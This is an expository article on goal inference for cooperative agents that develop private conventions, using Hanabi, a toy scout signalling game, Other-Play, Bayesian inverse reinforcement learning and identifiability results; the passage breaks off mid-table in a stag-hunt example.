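# Inferring Goals from the Play of Agents That Follow Private Conventions

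## What is a convention, and why does it hide an agent's aims from outsiders?

Goal inference means trying to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to turn this into a method. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of an agent's behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. Engineers use it when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to write down, as with good driving. Theory-of-mind models explain and predict an agent's actions by attributing goals and beliefs to it, and often some reasoning about what other agents believe.

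Both approaches have difficulty with agents that have learned to work together. Such agents often use moves as signals, sometimes ones that only they understand. An observer (here, a person or program that watches the agents, does not play, and was not party to their arrangements) sees a move and its direct effect. But the agent may have chosen the move only for how a partner will interpret it.

### Lewis's definition

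The philosopher David Lewis used game theory to analyse conventions in *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together and do not care which of two restaurants they choose.

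Under Lewis's definition, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when the following five conditions hold. The conditions must also be common knowledge in the group, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

1. Every member conforms to the regularity.
2. Every member expects the rest to conform.
3. The members have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
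4. So long as no more than one member departs from the regularity, every member prefers that nobody does.
5. There is another regularity, incompatible with this one, for which the members would have the same preference if the group had settled on it instead.

The fifth clause matters most for an observer. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work as well. So a stranger could know everything about the roads, the cars and the drivers' wish to stay alive, and still not be able to deduce which side people drive on.

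Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of the definition, and some of their objections matter for machines. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the requirement of common knowledge. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as an isolated society might with its only language. In his view, a convention is arbitrary because of the situation and its history, not because of what the participants think. His version suits neural networks because it doesn't require deciding what a network knows about its partner's knowledge.

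A less demanding definition is therefore enough here. A convention is a regularity that partners follow because the others follow it, where a different regularity would have served as well. Trained agents follow a convention because, in training, each agent's habit earned reward only in combination with the other's. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a convention gives an action meaning beyond its direct effect, which makes conventions a problem for an observer.

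### Hanabi

Much of the evidence on conventions among artificial agents comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI and described its rules in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The deck has 50 cards in five colours; each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own.

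On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card onto the table. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand, which uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card is not the next one in its stack, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. A team that loses all three lives scores zero under the published rules, though some researchers let it keep its points.

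According to Bard and colleagues, a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, far too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of 25 useful cards. Good teams get round this by giving hints that convey more than their literal meaning.

Suppose a player holds one red card, no red card is on the table, and a teammate hints "red". The rules guarantee only that the card is red. It could be a 5, and playing a 5 now would lose a life. But the teammate had other hints available and was unlikely to use a token on a useless one, so the player takes the hint to mean "play this card" and plays it. It is the red 1. Bard and colleagues distinguish what happened, which is the action's direct effect, from why it happened, which is the source of the extra information. The team could instead have used rank hints for cards to play and colour hints for cards to keep. Some trained agents discussed below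 do roughly that.

A literal reading takes a move only for its direct effect or stated content, so it misses the instruction in the red hint. With the move that players call the finesse, it gets the hinter's purpose backwards. Ann hints to Carol that one of Carol's cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which cannot be played until the red 1 is on the table, but Carol will assume it is playable and play it. Bob, whose turn comes before Carol's, can see her hand and the coming mistake. He asks why Ann would set it up, concludes that his own newest card must be the red 1, and plays it. Carol can then safely play the red 2, so one hint token has led to two successful plays. An onlooker who considered only the hint would conclude that Ann was steering a teammate into losing a life.

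### Partners and observers

The onlooker has to explain a move, while Bob, as the partner, only has to respond to it. A partner can respond very well without being able to explain the move. A trained network needs only a reliable link from "red hint" to "play that card", which it learns over many games in which wrong responses lower the score.

A partner who misreads a signal loses points, but an observer gets no such correction. The observer may form a coherent account of the wrong goal, and nothing in the game will contradict it. A team's success is therefore poor evidence that an outsider can understand its play.

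### The scout game

A much simpler game than Hanabi shows the same problem. Treasure is at site 1 in 70% of rounds and at site 2 in the other 30%. Only a scout sees where it is. The scout then steps on a red or a blue tile, and this choice does not directly affect the score. A digger sees the tile but not the treasure, and digs at one site. Both players score 1 if the treasure is there and 0 if it is not.

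The scout can step on red for site 1 and blue for site 2, or the other way round. Average scores depend on how the digger takes the tile:

| | Digger takes red to mean site 1 | Digger takes red to mean site 2 | Digger ignores the tile and digs at site 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scout steps on red for site 1** | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Scout steps on red for site 2** | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Two codes are perfect, and the rules favour neither. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the simplest signalling game, with two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, and finds the same pair of mirror-image solutions. The 0.7 column is also stable. If the digger ignores the tile, the scout has no reason to choose it with care, and if the scout chooses at random, the digger has no reason to look. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

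An observer who records only the scout's steps sees it step on red in 70% of rounds under one code and on blue in 70% of rounds under the other. Both scouts want the treasure found and neither cares about colour. Their steps differ only because each pair happened to learn a different code, but an observer who took the steps literally would conclude that one scout likes red and the other likes blue.

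### Self-play and cross-play

The accident happens in self-play, the usual way to train such agents, in which an agent's partners are copies of itself. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* models the learning with urns. The scout has one urn for each site, holding red and blue balls, and draws a ball to decide where to step. The digger has one urn for each colour, holding balls for the two sites. In the standard version of this model, a successful round adds another ball of the kind each player drew. At first the draws are random. Eventually, one colour happens to coincide with finds at site 1 slightly more often than the other. The added balls make that combination more likely in later rounds, so a small early imbalance grows into a fixed code. Another training run with different random numbers is just as likely to produce the opposite code.

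Researchers reveal this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If each code is equally likely, a scout and a digger from different runs will have matching codes half the time. They score 1 when their codes match and 0 otherwise, so they average 0.5, compared with 1.0 for a pair that trained together. The digger would do better by ignoring the scout, which would earn it 0.7. A digger paired with a stranger should therefore trust the tile only if the chance that their codes match is above 70%.

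Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, ran a similar experiment. One player sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and can switch on a light without losing points. The other must guess the animal, scoring 10 points if right and minus 10 if wrong. When agents from ten self-play runs were paired in every combination, about half the pairs scored plus 10 and the rest minus 10. Language models can fail in the same way without any training on the game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 settled on opposite meanings for the light, each reasoning that its own was the usual or natural one.

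Self-play became known for its success in games such as chess and Go, where this problem does not arise. MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain why in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game against any opponent, no matter who trained that opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because two agents can each play their part of a perfect solution and still fail together if the parts come from different solutions.

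In Hanabi, agents that play well with their own copies can fail almost completely with other partners. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested twelve agents trained by a strong self-play method of the time, with somewhat different network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own copies and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner read the hint as "play your second card". In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) paired 30 self-play agents in all 900 combinations. Scores were higher when the new partner more often chose the action that the agent's training partner would have chosen, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

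Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, treat a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores as the sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions. This gap is of limited use for inferring goals because, as Fukushima and Puphal point out, a drop in score with a new partner shows that there was a convention, but not what it was or where in the game the agents used it.

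### Other-Play: training without interchangeable labels

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is designed to prevent private codes from forming. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game that leave it unchanged. In the scout game, red and blue are interchangeable, but the sites are not, because site 1 holds the treasure more often.

Self-play searches for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest joint score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play searches for the pair with the highest average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's symmetries. In practice, each agent trains in its own version of the game, with labels reshuffled every episode, so it cannot assume that its partner's "red" is its own "red".

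In the scout game, if the colours are swapped for one player half the time, either perfect code averages 0.5, while always digging at site 1 still averages 0.7. Other-Play therefore selects always digging there. The paper's own example has the same structure. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Choosing at random among the nine gives an expected score of 0.11, so the sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, which self-play never picks.

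In Hanabi, the interchangeable labels are the five colours. Shuffling them raised the cross-play average of the twelve-agent group from 2.52 to 15.32, with almost no loss in self-play. It also made the agents easier for people to play with. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The trial was small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks.

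Other-Play removes only codes that give different meanings to interchangeable labels, such as the colours in Hanabi. An agent can still use a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", because shuffling the colours doesn't change that rule, and one of Hu and colleagues' agents did this. Most Other-Play runs settled on rank hints for cards to play, and an occasional run settled on colour hints. The shuffling doesn't affect that choice, because colour and rank are not interchangeable.

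Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that several incompatible strategies can all be best by Other-Play's own measure, and that the method does not consistently pick the same one. The effect appears in three-player Hanabi results from the 2021 paper on off-belief learning, a rival method that begins with agents trained to read past moves literally. Other-Play teams averaged 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 when the three players came from three different training runs. Yu and colleagues found that adding Other-Play lowered cross-play scores for all three training methods they tried.

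Those results are now out of date on agreement between training runs. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) showed that, in an idealised setting, a strong enough reward for keeping choices random during training leads to the same strategy from every starting point, and that this strategy treats interchangeable labels alike. In two-player Hanabi tests reported in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), agents trained this way scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play, while ordinary self-play agents scored 24.53 and 15.63.

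The same agents then played with a bot that follows conventions human players have written down and taught to one another. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. It scored 4.41 with the high-randomness agents, hardly better than its 3.96 with the ordinary self-play agents. So independent runs can agree almost perfectly with one another and still play very badly with a partner that learned different conventions. What an observer learns about one run's signals should carry over to the next, but the observer still has to decode them.

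## Why does inverse reinforcement learning infer the wrong goal from conventional moves?

IRL infers which reward would make the recorded moves sensible, but when those moves are conventional, it can infer the wrong reward with high confidence. It can therefore mislead an observer who uses it because they can't decode a team's signals. The scout game is small enough to show where the mistake occurs.

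### The calculation, step by step

In the Bayesian version of IRL, the observer starts with a list of candidate rewards and a prior probability for each. Next comes a choice model, which gives the probability that an agent pursuing a certain reward would take each action. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, use the standard one, which treats the agent as noisily rational:

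P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward under R the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well from then on. The sum runs over all available actions a′. The temperature λ controls how random the agent's choices are. Near zero the agent almost always takes the best action, and at very high values it chooses at random. Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's prior by the probability of the recorded actions under that candidate and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

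The observer records only the steps of the scout whose code is red for site 1 and blue for site 2. It considers three equally likely hypotheses: the scout likes red (reward 1 for a red tile, 0 for a blue one), likes blue, or has no preference. With a temperature of 1, a scout that likes red steps on red with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.731.

Suppose that 7 of the first 10 steps are red. "Likes red" gives any such sequence a probability of 0.731⁷ × 0.269³, or about 0.00217. "No preference" gives it 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098, and "likes blue" about 0.00004. Dividing each figure by the total gives the observer's new beliefs:

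| Hypothesis | Chance of a red step | Belief after 7 red steps in 10 | Belief after 70 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes red | 73.1% | 68.1% | 99.97% |
| No preference | 50% | 30.6% | 0.03% |
| Likes blue | 26.9% | 1.2% | almost 0 |

The scout doesn't care about colour, so the right answer on this list is "no preference". More data moves the observer further from that answer, because every ten rounds with seven red steps multiply the odds of "likes red" over "no preference" by about 2.2. A longer record reduces errors due to chance, but this error comes from the observer's wrong assumption about how the scout chooses.

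The share of red steps only reflects where the treasure tends to be. With these settings, "likes red" beats "no preference" in the long run whenever more than about 62% of the steps are red. If the treasure were at each site half the time, inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the same scout, using the same code, had no preference. Under the opposite code, the figures in the table would apply to blue instead of red.

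The observer infers the wrong goal because of its choice model. Its list of hypotheses also leaves out the scout's real goal, but adding "wants the treasure found" as a fourth hypothesis barely helps. On a literal reading, a tile does nothing to the treasure, so a scout with that goal has no reason to favour either colour, and the choice model predicts an even split, exactly as it does for "no preference". After 10 rounds, the observer would give "likes red" a probability of 52% and the true goal 23%. After 100 rounds, "likes red" would be at 99.93%.

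### Showing the observer the treasure

One thing missing from the record is the scout's private information. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical case with the same problem. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, conventional IRL may infer that B has the higher reward and that 25% of the doctors are making a mistake. The data fit equally well with doctors who are nearly always right and who used information that wasn't recorded.

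Benac and colleagues trust the doctors' decisions. Their method first fits one reward to all the cases, then finds the smallest case-by-case adjustments that would make the recorded decisions look optimal. Large adjustments suggest that a lot of information is missing. Applied to the scout, such a method could indicate that something unrecorded was driving the choice of tile. Benac and colleagues measure how much information is missing but do not try to recover it.

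Suppose the observer does see the treasure and fits a reward that depends on where it is. The reward gives w points for stepping on red when the treasure is at site 1, w points for stepping on blue when it is at site 2, and nothing otherwise. With w = 1, the choice model gives each step the scout took a probability of 73%. With w = 5, the probability is 99.3%, and it approaches 100% as w grows, so no reward could fit the record better.

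The reward is still wrong. It predicts the same steps if the digger is removed, although the scout then has nobody to signal to. It also predicts the same steps if the new digger has learned the opposite code, although every step would then send that digger to the wrong place. A trained scout may well keep stepping as before in both situations, but that would be habit, and further training with the new digger would remove it. The mistake would matter if an engineer used the fitted reward to train a robot that could dig for itself, because the robot would step on the correct tile and leave the treasure in the ground.

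The algebra shows what has happened. Write x for the treasure's site, a for the tile and d for the site where the digger digs, and let r(x, d) be 1 if the digger finds the treasure and 0 otherwise. The value to the scout of stepping on tile a is

Q(x, a) = Σ P(d | a) · r(x, d)

where the sum runs over the two sites. The scout's goal is r. The term P(d | a) describes the digger, who happens to dig at site 1 on seeing red. An observer who leaves the digger out has to explain Q with a reward for tiles alone, so the fitted reward absorbs P(d | a). It treats the partner's response as part of the scout's taste. As long as the digger never changes, nothing in the data will expose the error.

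Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, account for the partner when inferring rewards. Their method estimates the value of each agent's action by averaging over what the other agents are likely to do, then looks for rewards consistent with those averages. They tested it on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks cooperate to make and deliver soup. The expert pair that supplied the demonstrations scored 24.3 on average. Agents trained by single-agent IRL, applied to each cook separately, scored 0, and those trained by the new method scored 13.23.

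The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of goal inference. Agents that copied each expert's actions without inferring any reward also earned almost nothing (0.01), so treating the cooks separately hurts for reasons beyond goal inference. Overcooked also tests general teamwork rather than private signals. Even an observer who models both partners may find several rewards that fit the same joint play.

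### How much a wrong choice model matters

Every choice model has some errors, but some of them are harmless, such as a wrong temperature. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this error is equivalent to rescaling the reward. If an agent's inverse temperature is twice what the observer assumes, the observer infers the right reward multiplied by two, so it overestimates how strongly the agent cares about its goals but still identifies the right goals.

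Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for the noisily rational model, this is the only error under which the inferred reward still ranks every possible way of behaving in the correct order. For the most common alternative, in which the agent values some randomness for its own sake, only the corresponding error preserves that ranking. For a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, no error does.

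Skalse and Abate's results on environment dynamics, the rules that determine what happens after each action, matter more here. Their scale for the distance between two rewards runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the rewards already have almost nothing to do with each other. Under every standard model, even a tiny error in the assumed dynamics removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one.

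The scout game illustrates the ambiguity on which the proof depends. The theory covers single agents, but a digger whose responses never change can count as part of the scout's environment. The scout could be rewarded for stepping on the tile that matches the treasure or for the treasure being found. With a digger who knows the code, each step earns the same under both rewards, so the scout behaves identically and no record of its steps can show which reward it has. With a digger who responds differently, the same step can earn different amounts under the two rewards. An observer who has the wrong dynamics, or has left the digger out of them, has no basis for preferring the correct reward.

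These worst-case theorems show that a guarantee fails, but many inferences could still turn out fine in practice. Skalse and Abate note that one of their negative results, about small changes in the observed behaviour, depends on rewards so weak that they hardly distinguish one action from another. Still, ignoring a partner altogether is a large error about dynamics, and the scout calculation went wrong with an ordinary reward.

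The output will not necessarily look odd, either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that when the behavioural model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's actual reward. The software returns a number for each action, as it would if the model were right.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when behaviour points to a goal without achieving it. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a target, but the demonstrations were gestures in which the arm only reached towards the target. Three established methods, one of them a form of IRL, learned from these gestures and scored 0 or below, on a scale where 0 means the object ended no closer to the target than it began and 1 means it arrived. One would expect this from methods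 that treat a gesture as an attempt at the task.

A network trained on many gestures paired with the rewards they stood for scored 0.82, close to the 0.90 of an agent trained on the true reward, so the gestures did contain the goal. But the network was trained on 1,280 tasks with known rewards, and its guarantee holds only if new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples, so a network trained on one scout's code would get another scout's code backwards.

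### When the person being watched is trying to teach

Researchers had noticed that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) ignores the partner before anyone applied the point to private codes. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that classical IRL assumes a person who acts optimally in isolation. They studied a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows, and proved that the person can do better than acting as if alone by choosing actions that inform the robot.

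People do this without instruction. Ho and colleagues asked 60 participants, two of whom they later excluded, to cross a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants lost 2 points for stepping on a dangerous tile, and all of them knew which colours were safe. Some simply played, while others knew that another person would learn by watching them and then have to apply that knowledge on a different grid.

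Participants who were just playing took efficient routes, while those who were showing crossed several safe colours and looped back and forth over them. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the playing group. An observer who took the loops literally might wrongly infer that the participants liked walking in circles on purple squares.

A robot that expects to be taught can learn much more from the teaching. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a kitchen in which a robot had to work out which of four recipes a person wanted to cook. When the simulated person chose actions partly for what the robot would learn from them, and the robot interpreted them accordingly, the pair made the right dish 97% of the time. With standard IRL and the same amount of noise in the person's choices, they made it 46% of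 the time.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, explain why more careful reasoning within standard IRL doesn't close such a gap. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Placing the next block at the side is the only good move for shape A, while the side and the top are equally good for shape B. Suppose the person wants A, and the robot initially assigns A probability b. When the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in A can rise to at most 2b/(1 + b), no matter how rational it assumes the person is. If the belief starts at 30%, it rises to at most 46%, so the robot still bets on B and builds the wrong shape.

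A robot that expected the person to be teaching would do better. It would reason that someone who wanted B could have made that clear by building upwards, which makes no sense for A. Since the person chose the side placement instead, the robot would conclude that the goal is A.

### Literal and pedagogic: which mistake is worse?

That seems to argue for always assuming communication. But a robot can also be wrong in the other direction and find messages in behaviour that contains none. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared the two mistakes using four characters:

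- The *literal human* pursues the objective directly, with some noise.
- The *literal robot* infers the objective on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The *pedagogic human* chooses actions that will teach the literal robot.
- The *pedagogic robot* infers the objective on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Nobody walks on forbidden grass. If the robot starts undecided and sees someone take the pavement, it becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden if it assumes the human is literal, and certain if it assumes the human is pedagogic. When the human is actually literal and grass is allowed, the pedagogic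 robot will reach this false certainty on half of all walks.

Milli and Dragan proved that this lopsidedness is general. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human H and a robot R share, which could be points in a task or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal pair and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic pair. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality follows in one step. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with that human. H₁ is by definition at least as good a partner for R₀ as H₀ is. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ does no better with H₀ than R₀ does. The two mismatched pairs therefore rank second and last, which means that taking a teacher literally always does at least as well as taking a literal person for a teacher. The human needn't be an ideal teacher, as long as teaching does not make things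 worse for the literal robot.

They then tested the ranking on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot inferred the most probable of the eight reward functions from a participant's path across the grid. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

The two best results both came from people who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better with them than the pedagogic robot, though the difference was not significant. In simulations where the "people" followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. So real teachers must depart from the model in ways that worsen the performance of the robot that relies on it.

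Part of the explanation is that some of the teachers weren't really teaching. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell about ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But that drop would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead. The rest of its deficit came from departures from the model that nobody has identified, which I think is more worrying for anyone building a detailed model of how agents communicate.

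### Better prediction, worse inference

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people may not help it infer their goals. Milli and Dragan tried a blend of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted the teachers' moves far better than either alone, but the robot's inferences about the reward did not improve. They then used a small example to show that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals.

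There are two goals, θ₁ and θ₂, and three possible actions. Nine observations pair goals with actions. Under θ₁, the agent took x₁ twice and x₂ once. Under θ₂, it took x₂ twice and x₃ four times. Two models agree about θ₁ and disagree about θ₂:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both models, goal θ₁** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Model 1, goal θ₂** | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Model 2, goal θ₂** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

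Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it gives the nine actions a probability four times as high as model 2 does. To infer goals, the observer turns each model round with Bayes' rule, treating the two goals as equally likely beforehand. Actions x₁ and x₃ reveal the goal with certainty under both models, so only the three cases of x₂ matter. Model 1 gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after x₂, so its probability of getting all three right is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model 2 gives θ₂ a probability of 2/3, and θ₂ was the goal in two of the three cases, so it scores (1/3)(2/3)², about 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3. That would give 0.099 and reverse the result, but the tables themselves yield 2.)

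Model 2 scores higher here partly by luck. The observer assumed that the goals were equally common, although θ₂ accounts for six of the nine observations, and model 2's error happens to compensate for that mistake. With the correct prior of 2/3 for θ₂, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. The example still proves that a model can be more accurate in one sense and less accurate in the other. It also suggests that this is likely to happen when another of the observer's assumptions is wrong too.

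The scout shows the same problem more plainly. A reward for stepping on the tile that matches the treasure predicts the scout's moves perfectly, but it is the wrong goal. An observer who tested the model on new rounds with the same digger would find no errors.

### Is a private code just another kind of teaching?

A teacher and a scout both choose actions for their effect on someone else's beliefs, and both will puzzle an onlooker who assumes they are acting alone. But the teacher's message builds on the literal reading of those actions. People who cross every safe colour rely on the learner to reason that nobody would walk on a tile that loses points. Ho and colleagues found that even a standard IRL program that did not model teaching recovered the reward functions better from people who were showing than from people who were just playing.

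A scout's code doesn't help a literal observer in this way. If the scout had nobody to signal to, it would step on red and blue about equally often, and the observer would correctly conclude that it had no preference. Once the scout uses a code, the same observer becomes almost certain of a preference that doesn't exist. Communication has made the literal reading less accurate, which breaks the middle step of Milli and Dragan's proof, where the human's change of behaviour must not hurt the literal robot. Their theorem is about a robot that the human is addressing, whereas the scout is addressing the digger and was never rewarded in training for being clear to anyone else. The theorem's practical advice, to read literally when in doubt, therefore doesn't apply to an observer of private codes.

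An observer who only watches gives people no chance to correct a misreading, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's argument for the opposite policy doesn't apply here either. They argue that a robot that looks for messages responds more readily to what people do, and so leaves them more control over the outcome even when its model of them is inaccurate. That is a good reason for a helper to look for messages.

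Some conventions are arbitrary but can still be guessed. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the reverse would work just as well if both sides expected it. They note that people tend to settle on whichever option stands out, so an observer with the same sense of what stands out could often guess the convention. This helps less with machines, because the language models in Hayler and colleagues' light game disagreed about which meaning was natural.

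## Can a goal be identified when the convention is unknown?

The observer who decided that the scout liked red made a mistake by leaving the digger out of its model. With some records, though, an observer can't identify the goal whichever model it uses.

A goal is identifiable from a kind of data if enough of that data would distinguish it from every rival goal. It is not identifiable if some rival gives each possible record the same probability as it does. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probabilities of both goals by the same factor each round, so the odds between them never change. More rounds don't help, and neither does a better account of how the agents reason. The observer needs a different kind of data, or an assumption that can't be tested with the data it has.

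### Seeking or avoiding the treasure

Suppose that one team in the scout game wants to dig up the treasure, while another wants to leave it in the ground and scores only when the digger digs at the other site. The observer sees the tile and the dig but never learns where the treasure was. Both diggers dig at site 1 on red and at site 2 on blue, and the two scouts use opposite codes:

| Treasure is at | Team that seeks it | Team that avoids it |
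|---|---|---|
| **Site 1** | Red tile, dig at site 1 | Blue tile, dig at site 2 |
| **Site 2** | Blue tile, dig at site 2 | Red tile, dig at site 1 |

Both teams play perfectly, and every round looks like "red, site 1" or "blue, site 2". If the treasure is equally likely to be at either site, each of these happens half the time for both teams. Their records will therefore show the same pattern however many rounds are observed, even though their goals are opposites.

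The observer has trouble telling the goals apart because the code is unknown. An observer who knew that this scout steps on red when the treasure is at site 1 could do it after a single round, by checking whether the digger went to the treasure's site.

The usual 70/30 odds also help, provided the observer knows them. A seeking team digs at site 1 in 70% of rounds and an avoiding team does so in 30%, whatever codes they use. Each dig at site 1 therefore multiplies the odds of "seeking" over "avoiding" by 7/3, and each dig at site 2 divides them by 7/3. If the team is in fact seeking, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

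0.7 ln(7/3) − 0.3 ln(7/3) ≈ 0.34

per round, or 0.34 nats, the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural. Odds of 100 to 1 take 4.6 nats, so about 14 rounds. The tiles contribute nothing, because an observer who doesn't know the code finds red and blue equally compatible with either goal.

The observer has to know which site is more likely to hold the treasure, because a seeking team with the treasure mostly at site 1 leaves the same record as an avoiding team with the treasure mostly at site 2. The odds must also be reasonably uneven. At 55/45 the same confidence takes about 230 rounds, and at 51/49 it takes about 5,800. In principle the goal is identifiable at 51/49 and not at 50/50, but an observer with only a few hundred rounds could not reliably identify it in either case.

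An observer who can see the treasure can identify the team's goal much faster. One round is enough if the team never makes mistakes, and if it makes them 5% of the time, one round still gives odds of 19 to 1. This depends heavily on the assumption that the team is good at getting what it wants.

### What one equilibrium rules out

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which rewards are consistent with the observed behaviour of several agents. They assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own. The *feasible reward set* contains every assignment of rewards to the agents under which the observed strategies form a Nash equilibrium. An observer who has only the agents' behaviour has no basis for preferring one member of the set to another.

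For an equilibrium without randomness, they give the set an explicit form. Take a situation s and a joint action a in which all of agent i's partners do what the observer saw them do. Agent i's reward there must have the form

Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Aᵢ(s, a)

where P gives the chance of each next situation s′ and γ discounts later rewards. Vᵢ can be any function of the situation. Aᵢ is zero when agent i also plays its observed action, and zero or more when it does something else.

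The V terms add reward for being in a situation and subtract reward for moving on to the next. Over a whole game these amounts cancel, so they don't change any decision. Researchers call this potential shaping, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this ambiguity remains even for a single, somewhat random agent in a fixed environment. Aᵢ is what agent i would lose by departing from the equilibrium. An observer can infer from the agent's behaviour that this loss isn't negative, but not how large it is.

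When a partner departs, agent i's reward can be anything at all. (Freihaut and Ramponi print the formula as if it held for every joint action, but their definition and their own example both leave these rewards free.)

The example has two hunters who each choose Stag or Hare. In one version of the game they earn 3 each for hunting stag together, 1 each for hunting hare together and nothing if they choose differently. Both "Stag, Stag" and "Hare, Hare" are equilibria. Suppose the observer sees only "Stag, Stag". This implies that neither hunter would gain by switching to Hare alone, which gives two inequalities for a game with eight payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi list two very different games that also satisfy them:

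| Payoffs to hunters 1 and 2 | Stag, Stag | Stag, Hare | Hare, Stag | Hare, Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual game** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **First alternative** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Second alternative** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

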